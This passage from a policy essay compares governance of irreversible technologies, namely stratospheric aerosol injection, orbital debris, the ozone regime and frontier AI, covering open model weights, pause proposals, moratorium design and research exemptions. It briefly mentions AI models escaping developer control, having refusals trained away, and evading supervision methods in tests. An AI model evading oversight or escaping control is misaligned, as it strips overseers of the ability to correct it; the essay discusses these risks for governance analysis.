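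Parker and Irvine have the better case on ordinary interruptions, such as a strike, a change of government or an attack on one airbase. But their argument depends on spare aircraft already existing, since nobody could design and build a stratospheric fleet in a few months. Tang and Kemp identify a rarer danger that spare aircraft might not prevent, though they do not estimate its probability. They also point out that SAI would need almost perfect governance for several decades, which few international programmes have managed.

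Correcting the rules would be difficult because nobody would know for a long time whether a dose had been wrong, even though the operator could change it quickly. The Royal Society warns that scientists might need decades to detect the effect of SRM on surface temperatures with confidence, because the weather varies so much anyway. If the monsoon failed in the fifth year of a programme, India might blame SAI and the operator might blame chance, and neither could prove their claim.

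### AI: copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without telling anybody. They can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a developer that has published the weights later discovers a serious problem, it can delete its own copy and cancel the licence, but people who ignore the licence can keep using the model. Unlike CFCs, which eventually break down, copies of the weights last for as long as somebody keeps them.

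The capability is therefore permanent, but the harm it can do may shrink. Once software companies have used the same model to find and fix flaws in their own products, it is less useful to attackers. This works best where defenders can fix things quickly. A software patch may take days to write, but a vaccine against an engineered pathogen would take months to develop and would then have to reach billions of people.

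Economic dependence makes AI harder to stop as well as harder to recall. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general dilemma that governments can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI model, and no longer employs the people who did that work, cannot simply switch the model off. But it could keep using that model if training of more capable ones were halted. Such a halt would mainly hurt AI developers, chip makers and investors who are counting on further progress, and people who would have benefited from better models.

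### Does a pause store up progress?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development say it would make the eventual danger worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), and Nora Belrose developed it in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). It runs as follows:

1. During a pause, developers stop training larger models.
2. Manufacturers go on making better chips, and researchers go on finding more efficient training methods.
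3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once.
4. Capability then jumps, and society loses the chance to learn from the models that would have come in between.

Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models would normally triple every year. After a two-year pause, a developer could go straight to training a model with nine times as much computing power as the last one.

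One reply is that a pause would also slow the buildup of computing power. Companies buy AI chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so they would buy fewer if they couldn't. If available computing power grew by only 50% a year during the pause, the jump at the end would be 2.25-fold instead of ninefold. Another reply is that even a ninefold jump would only bring developers to where they would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two more years to prepare. Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the permitted level in stages.

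These replies work better for chips than for ideas. Governments can count chips, but a researcher can test a new training method on a small model and keep the result until the pause ends. Developers in countries outside the agreement could also catch up, leaving more companies competing at the frontier when the pause ends. The objection is therefore strongest against a short pause that covers only large training runs and ends all at once. Ending such a pause would resemble termination shock, in which greenhouse gases build up while geoengineering masks their warming, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated and how suddenly the masking stops.

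### Treaty speed and AI speed

Ozone diplomacy was fast by the standards of treaties. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and formal talks on the Protocol took only nine months. In an extreme scenario used by NOAA, uncontrolled ozone-depleting substances grow by 3 to 3.5% a year. Even at that rate, they would have grown by less than a tenth in the two and a half years between the two agreements.

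AI capability grows much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives an older, slower trend of one doubling every seven months.

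| Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (formal talks on the Protocol) | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 24 months (a fast treaty) | 100 times | 11 times |
| 30 months (Vienna to Montreal) | 320 times | 20 times |

At the current pace, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double nearly seven times during a two-year negotiation, a roughly hundredfold increase. METR found that the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, or a few days' work. By the end of the negotiation, the rules would have to cover models that can manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

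That is an extrapolation, and the trend may not last. *metr time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reported early in the year that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Forecasts have also been too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee who had made predictions for the year in January found the ones on software far too conservative a month later.

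The comparison is only a rough guide, even if the trend continues. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that handles tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for many uses, although Fox notes that horizons at 80% reliability are shorter but grow in much the same way. The treaty figures make diplomacy look faster than it was, because they leave out the eleven years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Vienna Convention, and the first limits on CFCs took effect only in 1989. But a government can restrict companies on its own territory much faster than it can negotiate a treaty.

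### Who can afford trial and error

Governments had time to correct mistakes in the ozone regime. The harm grew slowly, scientists could measure the gases, and governments tightened the limits several times before the damage became unmanageable. They can correct debris rules in the same way for low orbits, where atmospheric drag brings debris down within years. At 800 kilometres and above, debris left by a mistake can stay in orbit for centuries.

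Safe trial and error can teach little about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), because a programme large enough to have a detectable effect on rainfall would be dangerous to end abruptly.

Whether a mistake with AI can be undone depends largely on who holds the model's weights. A developer can correct many faults in a model it runs itself, as long as the first failure is not a catastrophe and the model has not escaped the developer's control. Once a developer has published the weights of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, no later rule can bring them back. Developers and regulators therefore have to find such a capability before publication, while the developer can still switch the model off.

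## Moratoria and the conditions for lifting them

Governments may want to stop everyone from taking an irreversible step until they know more. A moratorium does this by suspending an activity until a set date or until certain conditions are met.

Journalists and campaigners also use the word "moratorium" for other arrangements. A permanent ban has no end date or condition for lifting it, so it lasts until lawmakers repeal it. In a non-use agreement, states promise not to use a technology, usually for good and often before anyone has built it. A phase-out, such as the Montreal Protocol's, ends an existing activity by set dates. A voluntary pause lasts only as long as its participants want it to.

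These differences affect who will sign. A company that hopes to resume its work may accept a moratorium even though it would fight a ban. An opponent of that work may accept the same moratorium, expecting that nobody will ever meet the conditions. If both sign, their disagreement surfaces years later, when somebody announces that the conditions have been met.

A complete moratorium settles seven things:

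1. The activity covered, meaning what people have to stop doing.
2. The threshold, or how large or powerful a project must be before the rule applies.
3. Who has to obey.
4. The duration.
5. The lifting condition, meaning what has to be true before work can resume.
6. The judge, who decides whether that condition holds.
7. Verification, or how anyone would find out about a breach.

### The 2010 decision on geoengineering

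The nearest thing to a worldwide moratorium on SRM is guidance that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that protects species and ecosystems, adopted in October 2010. The guidance, one paragraph in a long decision, is that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place for the time being. The full wording is in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*.

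The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity defined geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces incoming sunlight, or increases the storage of carbon from the air, on a large scale and in a way that may affect biodiversity. This covers stratospheric aerosol injection as well as ocean fertilisation, in which ships spread iron or other nutrients so that algae absorb carbon dioxide. The definition was provisional, and in 2012 the parties listed it alongside others without choosing between them. They also did not define "large scale". A balloon carrying a kilogram of sulphur dioxide is surely too small to count and a fleet that cools the planet by 1°C is surely large enough, but a government running a big outdoor test could argue that the guidance did not apply.

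The suspension lasts until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for geoengineering and "appropriate consideration" of its environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The guidance also refers to the lack of effective global regulation, so a government might argue that a working international regulator would also end the suspension. Small, controlled research studies are exempt under certain conditions.

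The parties did not say who decides whether the science is adequate. Presumably they would decide themselves, and because in practice they act by consensus, a single government could keep the suspension in place. The ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) reports that Saudi Arabia alone used this power over a related text at the 2024 meeting in Cali, forcing the other parties to delete a paragraph warning that geoengineering could do serious and irreversible harm.

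Whether governments must follow the guidance is disputed. Its opening words only invite them to consider it, "according to national circumstances and priorities". Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes the decision only as discouraging large-scale geoengineering. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, calls the decision a de facto moratorium. ETC Group, another campaign group, argues that the parties strengthened it at Cali, where they urged one another to ensure its implementation.

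The wording urges governments but does not bind them, although the campaigners are right that it became firmer and that governments have repeatedly reaffirmed it. The treaty gives the conference of its parties no general power to make binding rules by decision, so a government that approved SAI would be ignoring guidance rather than breaking the law. It might still breach other duties, such as the general duty in international law to prevent significant harm to other states.

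The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and seem to have left the moratorium unchanged. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates at a preparatory meeting a year earlier agreed to delete a paragraph on the geoengineering decisions from the draft for Yerevan. The deletion did not cancel those decisions, but it kept the subject out of the text. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) includes forests, invasive species and synthetic biology among its scientific topics, but not geoengineering. Eight days after the conference closed, HOME Alliance, which would have had every reason to publicize a new moratorium, was still asking governments to uphold the existing one.

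The Convention has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026), but the United States signed and never ratified it. This gap is serious because Horton and colleagues think the United States is one of only two countries that could keep SAI going against strong opposition. American companies such as Make Sunsets also operate outside the Convention's reach.

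Governments' own reports are the only check on whether they follow the guidance. The Convention's secretariat asked governments in 2013 and again in 2015 what they had done to carry it out, and five answered: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, a page in the UN's database of environmental treaties, reproduces a later decision noting that "very few" parties had responded. Most governments may have stayed silent because they had no geoengineering to report, but the five replies don't show whether the others were complying.

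### Other restraints on solar geoengineering

Binding law exists for a smaller part of the field, at least on paper. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. Under the amendment, governments may not allow anyone to place material in the sea for a listed purpose unless the list provides for a permit. So far the only listed activity is ocean fertilisation, which governments could permit only for genuine research. The parties have discussed other techniques, including marine cloud brightening, in which ships spray sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. SAI lies outside the amendment because its particles go into the stratosphere.

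The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the Protocol's fifty-odd parties have accepted it. More than a decade after its adoption, only a handful had. Many governments never accepted this narrower rule but repeatedly joined the consensus reaffirming the biodiversity guidance, probably in part because the guidance required so little of them.

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that academics launched in January 2022, asks governments to commit to refusing public funding for developing the technology, banning outdoor experiments, refusing patents, refusing to deploy anything that others develop, and opposing the technology's acceptance as a policy option in international bodies. The campaigners offer no condition for lifting these restrictions because they believe that today's international institutions could never govern a planetary programme fairly and effectively.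 Answering that objection would take a different kind of world politics rather than more climate research, and the campaigners do not expect such a change in time to matter for climate policy.

African states have called for non-use of solar geoengineering three times since 2023, and Pacific island nations have echoed them, according to *From moratorium to mandate*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

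On 21 April 2026 the foreign ministers of the European Union called for "a moratorium on deployment of SRM technologies" in one paragraph of the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), which is mostly about energy security and emissions. The moratorium would cover only deployment, and the ministers promised to keep discussing international governance, including of research. They set no threshold, end date or condition for lifting it. Council conclusions are political statements, not law.

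The Centre for Future Generations supports the call but warns governments against extending it to research. It also points out that the EU could not detect another state's tests. If a rival power began injecting particles in the southern hemisphere, European governments might have to rely on the United States to tell them. The EU has spent less than €7 million on stratospheric aerosol injection research in more than a decade.

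Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Their laws forbid releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. This includes cloud seeding, an old method of encouraging local rain. In Florida, a violation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and the state relies on airports and members of the public to report suspicious flights. Both bans are permanent and carry real penalties. They could stop a start-up from launching balloons in Florida, but not protect people there from stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) carried out elsewhere, because particles released in the stratosphere over Brazil or the Pacific would still reach the sky over Florida.

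### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

Governments working on orbital debris were able to state a rule in one sentence. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile, leaving about 1,500 trackable pieces and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. Five months later Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to their target without first going into orbit.

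In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, and nearly forty states have since made the pledge. Of the four states that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States voted for the resolution. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Russia and China objected that the pledge restricted tests but left states free to develop, keep and use the weapons, and they preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space.

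By the end of 2025 no state had carried out another destructive test, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. States destroyed satellites with missiles only four times between 2007 and 2021, or about once every four years. If tests came at random at that rate, four years would pass without one about a third of the time, even without the pledge.

The pledge is still unusually clear. A missile either breaks up a satellite or doesn't, so diplomats didn't have to negotiate a threshold. Early-warning satellites can locate the launch by its heat, and radars belonging to several governments and private companies can then count the fragments. Verification requires no inspections on any state's territory. A state that broke its promise would be publicly identified within days, although too late to prevent the debris.

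The United States also gave up little by making the promise. American engineers can still develop interceptors and test them by aiming at an empty point in space or flying them past a target. The American armed forces keep other ways to disable a satellite, such as jamming its signals. The United States also has more satellites to lose to debris than any other country. The pledge has no condition for lifting it, but one is hardly necessary, because few people in the United States have much reason to want such tests to resume.

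### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

Three proposals show how calls for an AI moratorium have developed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about uncontrollable AI for two decades, published a draft treaty.

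| Part | 2023 pause letter | 2025 statement | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Training new AI models | Developing superintelligence | Training new AI models, and some research |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4" | AI that far outperforms all humans at almost every mental task | 10²⁴ computing operations, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Who has to obey | All AI laboratories | Not stated | States that join, led by the United States and China |
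| Duration | At least six months | No fixed end | No fixed end |
| Lifting condition | None beyond the six months | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | Bodies created by the treaty |
| Verification | "Public and verifiable", but no method | None | Chip tracking and inspections |

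No leading developer paused in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter calling for a pause lacked technical detail about where one was needed, but also that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The letter helped make the subject respectable in politics, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration that November. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT had already alarmed many governments.

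The letter's threshold would have been hard to apply even to willing companies. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and a developer often cannot tell how capable a model will be until training has finished. The 2025 statement is even harder to apply because it prohibits a result that developers may not foresee. A company could train a model that it expects to be somewhat better than its last one and find that it is superintelligent. The company would have broken the rule unknowingly, and by then enforcement may be impossible. Any law based on the statement would need a warning threshold well short of superintelligence, based on something a developer can measure beforehand.

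MIRI's draft would bar developers from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

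The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone hiding an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, using 10²² operations, in about two weeks, but would need about four years to train a prohibited one, using 10²⁴. They could get around this by linking several hidden clusters, so the treaty's bodies would also have to track chips from the factory onward.

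This is by far the most complete of the three designs. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist and that better training methods could weaken its limits. Its condition for lifting the moratorium is not much more exact than the 2010 standard of an "adequate scientific basis". The draft creates institutions that could judge whether the condition has been met, but it cannot specify what evidence should persuade them.

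### Is any AI activity as easy to check?

Starting a large training run is a definite act, but outsiders can't see it. Satellites can photograph a data centre and detect its heat, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Releasing a model to customers is visible, but a company can use a far more capable model internally for months, and that model could escape control or help its makers build a successor.

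Other promises are simple but cannot be checked. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command systems.

Publishing a model's weights is the step in AI development most like destroying a satellite. The developer does it publicly, on a particular day, and the effects cannot be reversed. A group of governments could pledge that no company under their jurisdiction will publish the weights of a model that can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Because anyone can download published weights and test what the model can do, researchers anywhere could expose a breach.

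Such a pledge would still be harder to agree on than the anti-satellite one. It needs a threshold, because most published models are harmless enough and many are useful, whereas breaking up almost any satellite leaves debris. Experts would have to agree on how much help counts as serious and how to test for it without teaching people to make weapons. A thief could also publish the weights anonymously, which would leave the developer's government arguing about whether it had broken the pledge.

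The burden would also fall unevenly. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights private, so they would give up little. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and have built much of their international business on doing so. Russia and China rejected a test pledge that they thought suited the United States, and China could reasonably see this one the same way.

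Even a perfect pledge not to publish model weights would not prevent harm from a model running on its developer's servers, or stop a state from stealing weights and keeping them to itself. But it would address the kind of release that is hardest to reverse, and governments could adopt it without first agreeing on how to monitor every data centre.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The case for suspending deployment of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) or a very capable AI model is that waiting would delay the benefits by a few years if the technology is safe, while deploying it may leave no chance to correct the mistake if it is catastrophic. Governments should therefore ask the people who want to go ahead to show that it is safe.

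A small calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the activity is catastrophic, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the benefits lost through delay if it is safe. Let *q* be the chance that a moratorium reveals the danger, if there is one, in time for everyone to give the activity up. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of *pqL* at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, so it is worthwhile if:

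*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *L* is 100 and *c* is 2. The left-hand side is then 5*q* and the right-hand side is 1.9, so the moratorium is worthwhile if it has more than a 38% chance of revealing the danger. In this model, a moratorium helps only if people learn something during it. The model leaves out false alarms, in which people give up something safe, and including them would make waiting less attractive.

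Critics of moratoria can dispute every term in this sum, but their best argument is about *q*. Scientists cannot fully test SAI without deploying it, and nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist. If lifting a moratorium requires the results of such tests, the condition can never be met. *q* then stays low while *c* grows every year, and the moratorium becomes a permanent ban, even though its supporters never had to argue for one.

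Supporters can reply that partial evidence is still useful. Researchers can test whether their methods for supervising AI catch weaker models that try to evade them, and failure would be a good reason not to build stronger ones. Regulators also approve aircraft and medicines on incomplete knowledge, after increasingly demanding tests. But supporters need to give critics a list of the tests they would require. Without one, developers cannot qualify for permission, and scientists cannot tell whether they are making progress.

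Some supporters of a moratorium go further and argue that if no evidence could ever show an activity is safe, people should not do it. This argument is strong if the possible loss is human extinction. But it is an argument for a ban, and governments that accept it should say that they want a ban.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed on which experiments could resume and with what precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and they broadly trusted one another to judge the risks.

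In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and to reconsider after a scientific assessment by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting safe catches. The commission accepted the method in principle but never used it to allow any commercial whaling. Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, and many governments had come to oppose whaling regardless of the state of whale stocks. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling that year, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

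Opponents of whaling may well regard that as a success, since whales recovered in many places. For anyone negotiating an AI moratorium, it is a warning about trust, because a developer or government that expects the other side to change the conditions for resuming has little reason to stop. The *Statement on Superintelligence* raises this concern by making scientific consensus a condition, since a determined minority of scientists could always deny that a consensus exists. Its other condition, public support, could at least be measured by polling, within limits.

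Critics also argue that moratoria restrain only the cautious. Suppose there is a chance *r* that somebody outside the agreement goes ahead and causes the disaster. The moratorium prevents the disaster only if nobody does this, so the left-hand side becomes *pq*(1 − *r*)*L*. With the same numbers as before and a 60% chance that waiting reveals the danger, waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 37%. The danger may even increase if careful AI companies stop and careless ones continue, because the most capable models will then belong to the people who worry least about them.

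The usual reply is to make restraint conditional, so that an agreement takes effect only after all the important actors have joined and nobody has to stop alone. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule, requiring ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. For frontier AI, few enough states are essential for such a rule to be practical. It solves the problem of stopping first, but leaves open what to do if China or the United States refuses to join.

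The cases differ most in how much harm a moratorium would do. A moratorium on deploying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would do almost none today, because no government is ready to begin. It would do serious harm if warming became deadly and SAI could have reduced it. A moratorium on more capable AI would do serious harm from the start. Patients might wait longer for treatments that a better model would have helped to find, and some would die. Existing models would stay in use, which would limit the harm but not stop it from growing each year.

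Negotiators can limit these drawbacks through the voting rule. If lifting a moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, as with whaling, just over a quarter of the members can make it permanent, and if renewing it takes that majority, the same minority can end it before anyone has learned anything from it. It makes sense for a moratorium to continue by default when it covers an irreversible step, such as publishing model weights that could help someone make a pathogen. For training runs that a developer can stop and inspect, governments could let the moratorium lapse after two years unless they voted to renew it. They could also set the safety tests before anyone knew which company would pass them.

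## Exemptions for research

A moratorium is worth its drawbacks only if people learn something while it lasts, so most proposals let some research continue. A research exemption permits certain research while the wider activity stays restricted. Drafters can define the permitted research by its scale, purpose or setting, or by who carries it out.

### Four boundaries and how they fail

Limits on scale are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to take a measurement. But researchers can get around them by splitting a large project into many small ones. Scale is also the wrong test where tiny amounts are dangerous. For example, a few drops of a new virus could start an epidemic.

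When a rule allows an activity only for certain purposes, people are tempted to relabel what they do. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government permit its citizens to kill whales for scientific research. Japan began issuing such permits in 1987, as the moratorium on commercial whaling was taking effect, and the whalers sold the meat. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's then-current Antarctic programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales, did not qualify for this exemption. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated scientific aims and left Japan's motives aside. The test is sensible, but Japan had been issuing permits for 27 years before a court applied it.

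A rule based on where research takes place is only as reliable as the site's containment. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through damaged drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Rules about who may do research have a different weakness, because organisations change. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, added a for-profit arm four years later, and now has hundreds of millions of users.

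The Montreal Protocol's exemption for laboratory uses avoids most of these problems. Since the 1990s its parties have let chemists keep using small amounts of banned substances, for example as solvents or as standards for calibrating instruments. Suppliers must sell these substances at high purity, in cylinders smaller than three litres or glass ampoules of ten millilitres or less, with a label restricting them to laboratory use. The parties have narrowed the exemption as alternatives appeared. In 1999 they decided to remove three uses, including forensic fingerprinting.

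This exemption is safe because the harm from these chemicals depends on the quantity released, so a few ampoules hardly matter, and because nothing the chemists learn makes it easier to destroy the ozone layer. Small experiments on solar geoengineering also release too little material to do much harm, but their opponents argue that what scientists learn could help somebody deploy the technology.

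### How small is small?

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 guidance, which discourages geoengineering for the time being, makes an exception for small-scale studies that meet certain conditions. They must take place "in a controlled setting", be needed to gather specific scientific data, undergo a thorough prior assessment of their environmental impact, and respect the duty of states not to damage the environment beyond their borders.

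The parties defined neither "small" nor "controlled". If a controlled setting means a laboratory, the exception permits almost nothing that the guidance would otherwise have discouraged, because indoor work hardly affects biodiversity. If it can include the open air, it is unclear what counts as control over particles that the wind carries away. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), read the guidance permissively. It noted that the guidance covers only activities that may affect biodiversity, so the smallest experiments usually fall outside it and need no exception. The campaign group ETC Group (2010) read the guidance as a prohibition with narrow exceptions, and gave computer modelling as an example of work that could continue.

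Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, proposed regulating experiments by their radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, averaged over the planet and a year. They proposed a moratorium on experiments above 10⁻² watts per square metre. Research below 10⁻⁶ could go ahead if scientists announced their plans in a public registry, disclosed their results and followed existing safety rules. Parson explained in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) that the upper figure was about a hundredth of the forcing humans had already caused, and roughly the smallest change that a decade of monitoring could detect.

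If ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year produced a forcing of 1 watt per square metre, and forcing scaled in proportion, the moratorium would begin at roughly 100,000 tonnes a year and the free zone would end at roughly 10 tonnes a year. Because the limits apply to average forcing, an experiment could dim the sunlight over 1,000 square kilometres by 10 watts per square metre for 18 days and still stay below the lower limit.

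Parson and Keith preferred to regulate experiments by scale rather than purpose because many useful experiments disturb the air less than ordinary commercial activities. Only their purpose makes them geoengineering, so heavy regulation would encourage scientists to disguise that purpose. This is a good argument against relying on purpose alone. But Parson and Keith did not say how to regulate experiments between their two limits, which differ by a factor of 10,000. They expected few scientists to want to run any. The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton objected in *Geoengineering* that they had not supported their claim that only the two extremes needed urgent action.

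*Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen plausible experiments and sorts them into three phases. Scientists could do some of them under existing rules, while the largest would need new institutions. A middle group is technically feasible and scientifically valuable but likely to cross regulatory thresholds, and its governance remains underdeveloped.

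### A balloon that never flew

The best-known attempt at an experiment in the stratosphere had problems that no limit on scale could have prevented. Harvard researchers, including Keith, proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment in 2014. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, they planned to release 100 grams to 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, from a balloon and watch how the material spread. That is at most one five-thousandth of the 10 tonnes in the rough conversion above.

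Their first test flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have released nothing. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the Swedish Space Corporation called it off under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. The project's own advisory committee had recommended waiting until the Swedish public, including Indigenous groups, had a proper say. The researchers abandoned the experiment in March 2024. Project leader Frank Keutsch said it was time to pursue other lines of research, in an email to the news service E&E quoted by Scientific American.

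The Saami Council objected to methods that "might result in technology used to manipulate the Earth's atmosphere". It was worried about where the research might lead, so assurances about two kilograms of chalk dust did not address its objection. The researchers had set up outside oversight, but the people under the flight path had no part in the early decisions.

### What a public funder asks for

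The British research agency ARIA seems to have learned from this. It funds 22 teams in its programme on cooling the climate, and its *Programme oversight + governance* requires that the effects of any outdoor experiment disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and that the experiment release no toxic materials. Researchers must consult local people before ARIA approves a site, and ARIA puts the experiment on hold if support is too weak. Independent assessors examine the environmental and legal questions. The teams have signed a binding pledge to publish all experimental data and let other researchers use any patents free of charge.

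An independent committee then reviews the plan, but ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. The committee can criticise that decision in public, and ARIA has promised to explain any departure from the committee's advice. This oversight is much stronger than a company's own code of conduct, though ARIA still decides whether research it wants done is acceptable.

The 24-hour rule is hard to meet in SAI research, since particles can stay in the stratosphere for a year or more. One project that ARIA announced in 2025 would avoid this problem by carrying tiny samples of mineral dust up on a balloon and bringing them all back. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reported in April 2026 that two of the programme's five outdoor projects were running at existing sites. One pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, and the other tests cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef.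 The other three projects were still choosing sites.

ARIA's conditions bind only the teams it pays. It also funded three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over SAI. None of the three groups agreed on a framework, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). The players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. These were role-playing exercises, but Japan's whaling permits suggest that real governments would do the same.

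### Research with something to sell

Scale and purpose can give opposite answers about whether an activity should be exempt as research. Make Sunsets sells credits for the cooling that its balloons supposedly provide, so its launches count as deployment if judged by purpose. But the tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide it had reported by 2025 is about one per cent of the 10 tonnes that, by the same rough conversion, Parson and Keith's lower limit would allow. A rule based on scale alone would therefore let the company continue. It may still stop for lack of money, since *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) puts its remaining cash at 13 months' worth.

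Stardust is the harder case because it does develop and test particles, as a publicly funded laboratory might. Young reports that the company wants governments as customers (*Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). A study of how its particles behave in the air could be sound science and also help develop a product that its investors need somebody to buy. If the study finds a serious danger, the company has a financial reason to play it down.

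Banning all companies from research would also exclude those that make instruments or aircraft for public laboratories. A better condition is that anyone who claims the exemption must publish the data, as in ARIA's pledge. Stardust could accept this and still sell its particles, but outsiders could at least check its claims. A company that refused would struggle to justify calling its work science.

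### Can a small test tell us anything?

Some opponents of SRM would ban all outdoor experiments. In May 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper that found current science does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change. UNEP still accepted limited research under globally coordinated oversight, writing that "precaution does not mean paralysis" (findings posted to a mailing list by de Richter, 2026).

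Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues (2026), in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, replied that UNEP had the precautionary principle backwards. Wewerinke-Singh and others developed the case in a journal article that November, which the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. Its main argument has six steps:

1. If an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, precaution restrains it until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.
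2. The people who want to go ahead have to supply that evidence.
3. Solar geoengineering may cause such harm.
4. No small test can show how the whole climate, and the ecosystems that depend on it, would respond.
5. A test large enough to show this would impose the very risks it was meant to assess.
6. Nobody can therefore obtain the evidence safely, so precaution requires governments to rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment.

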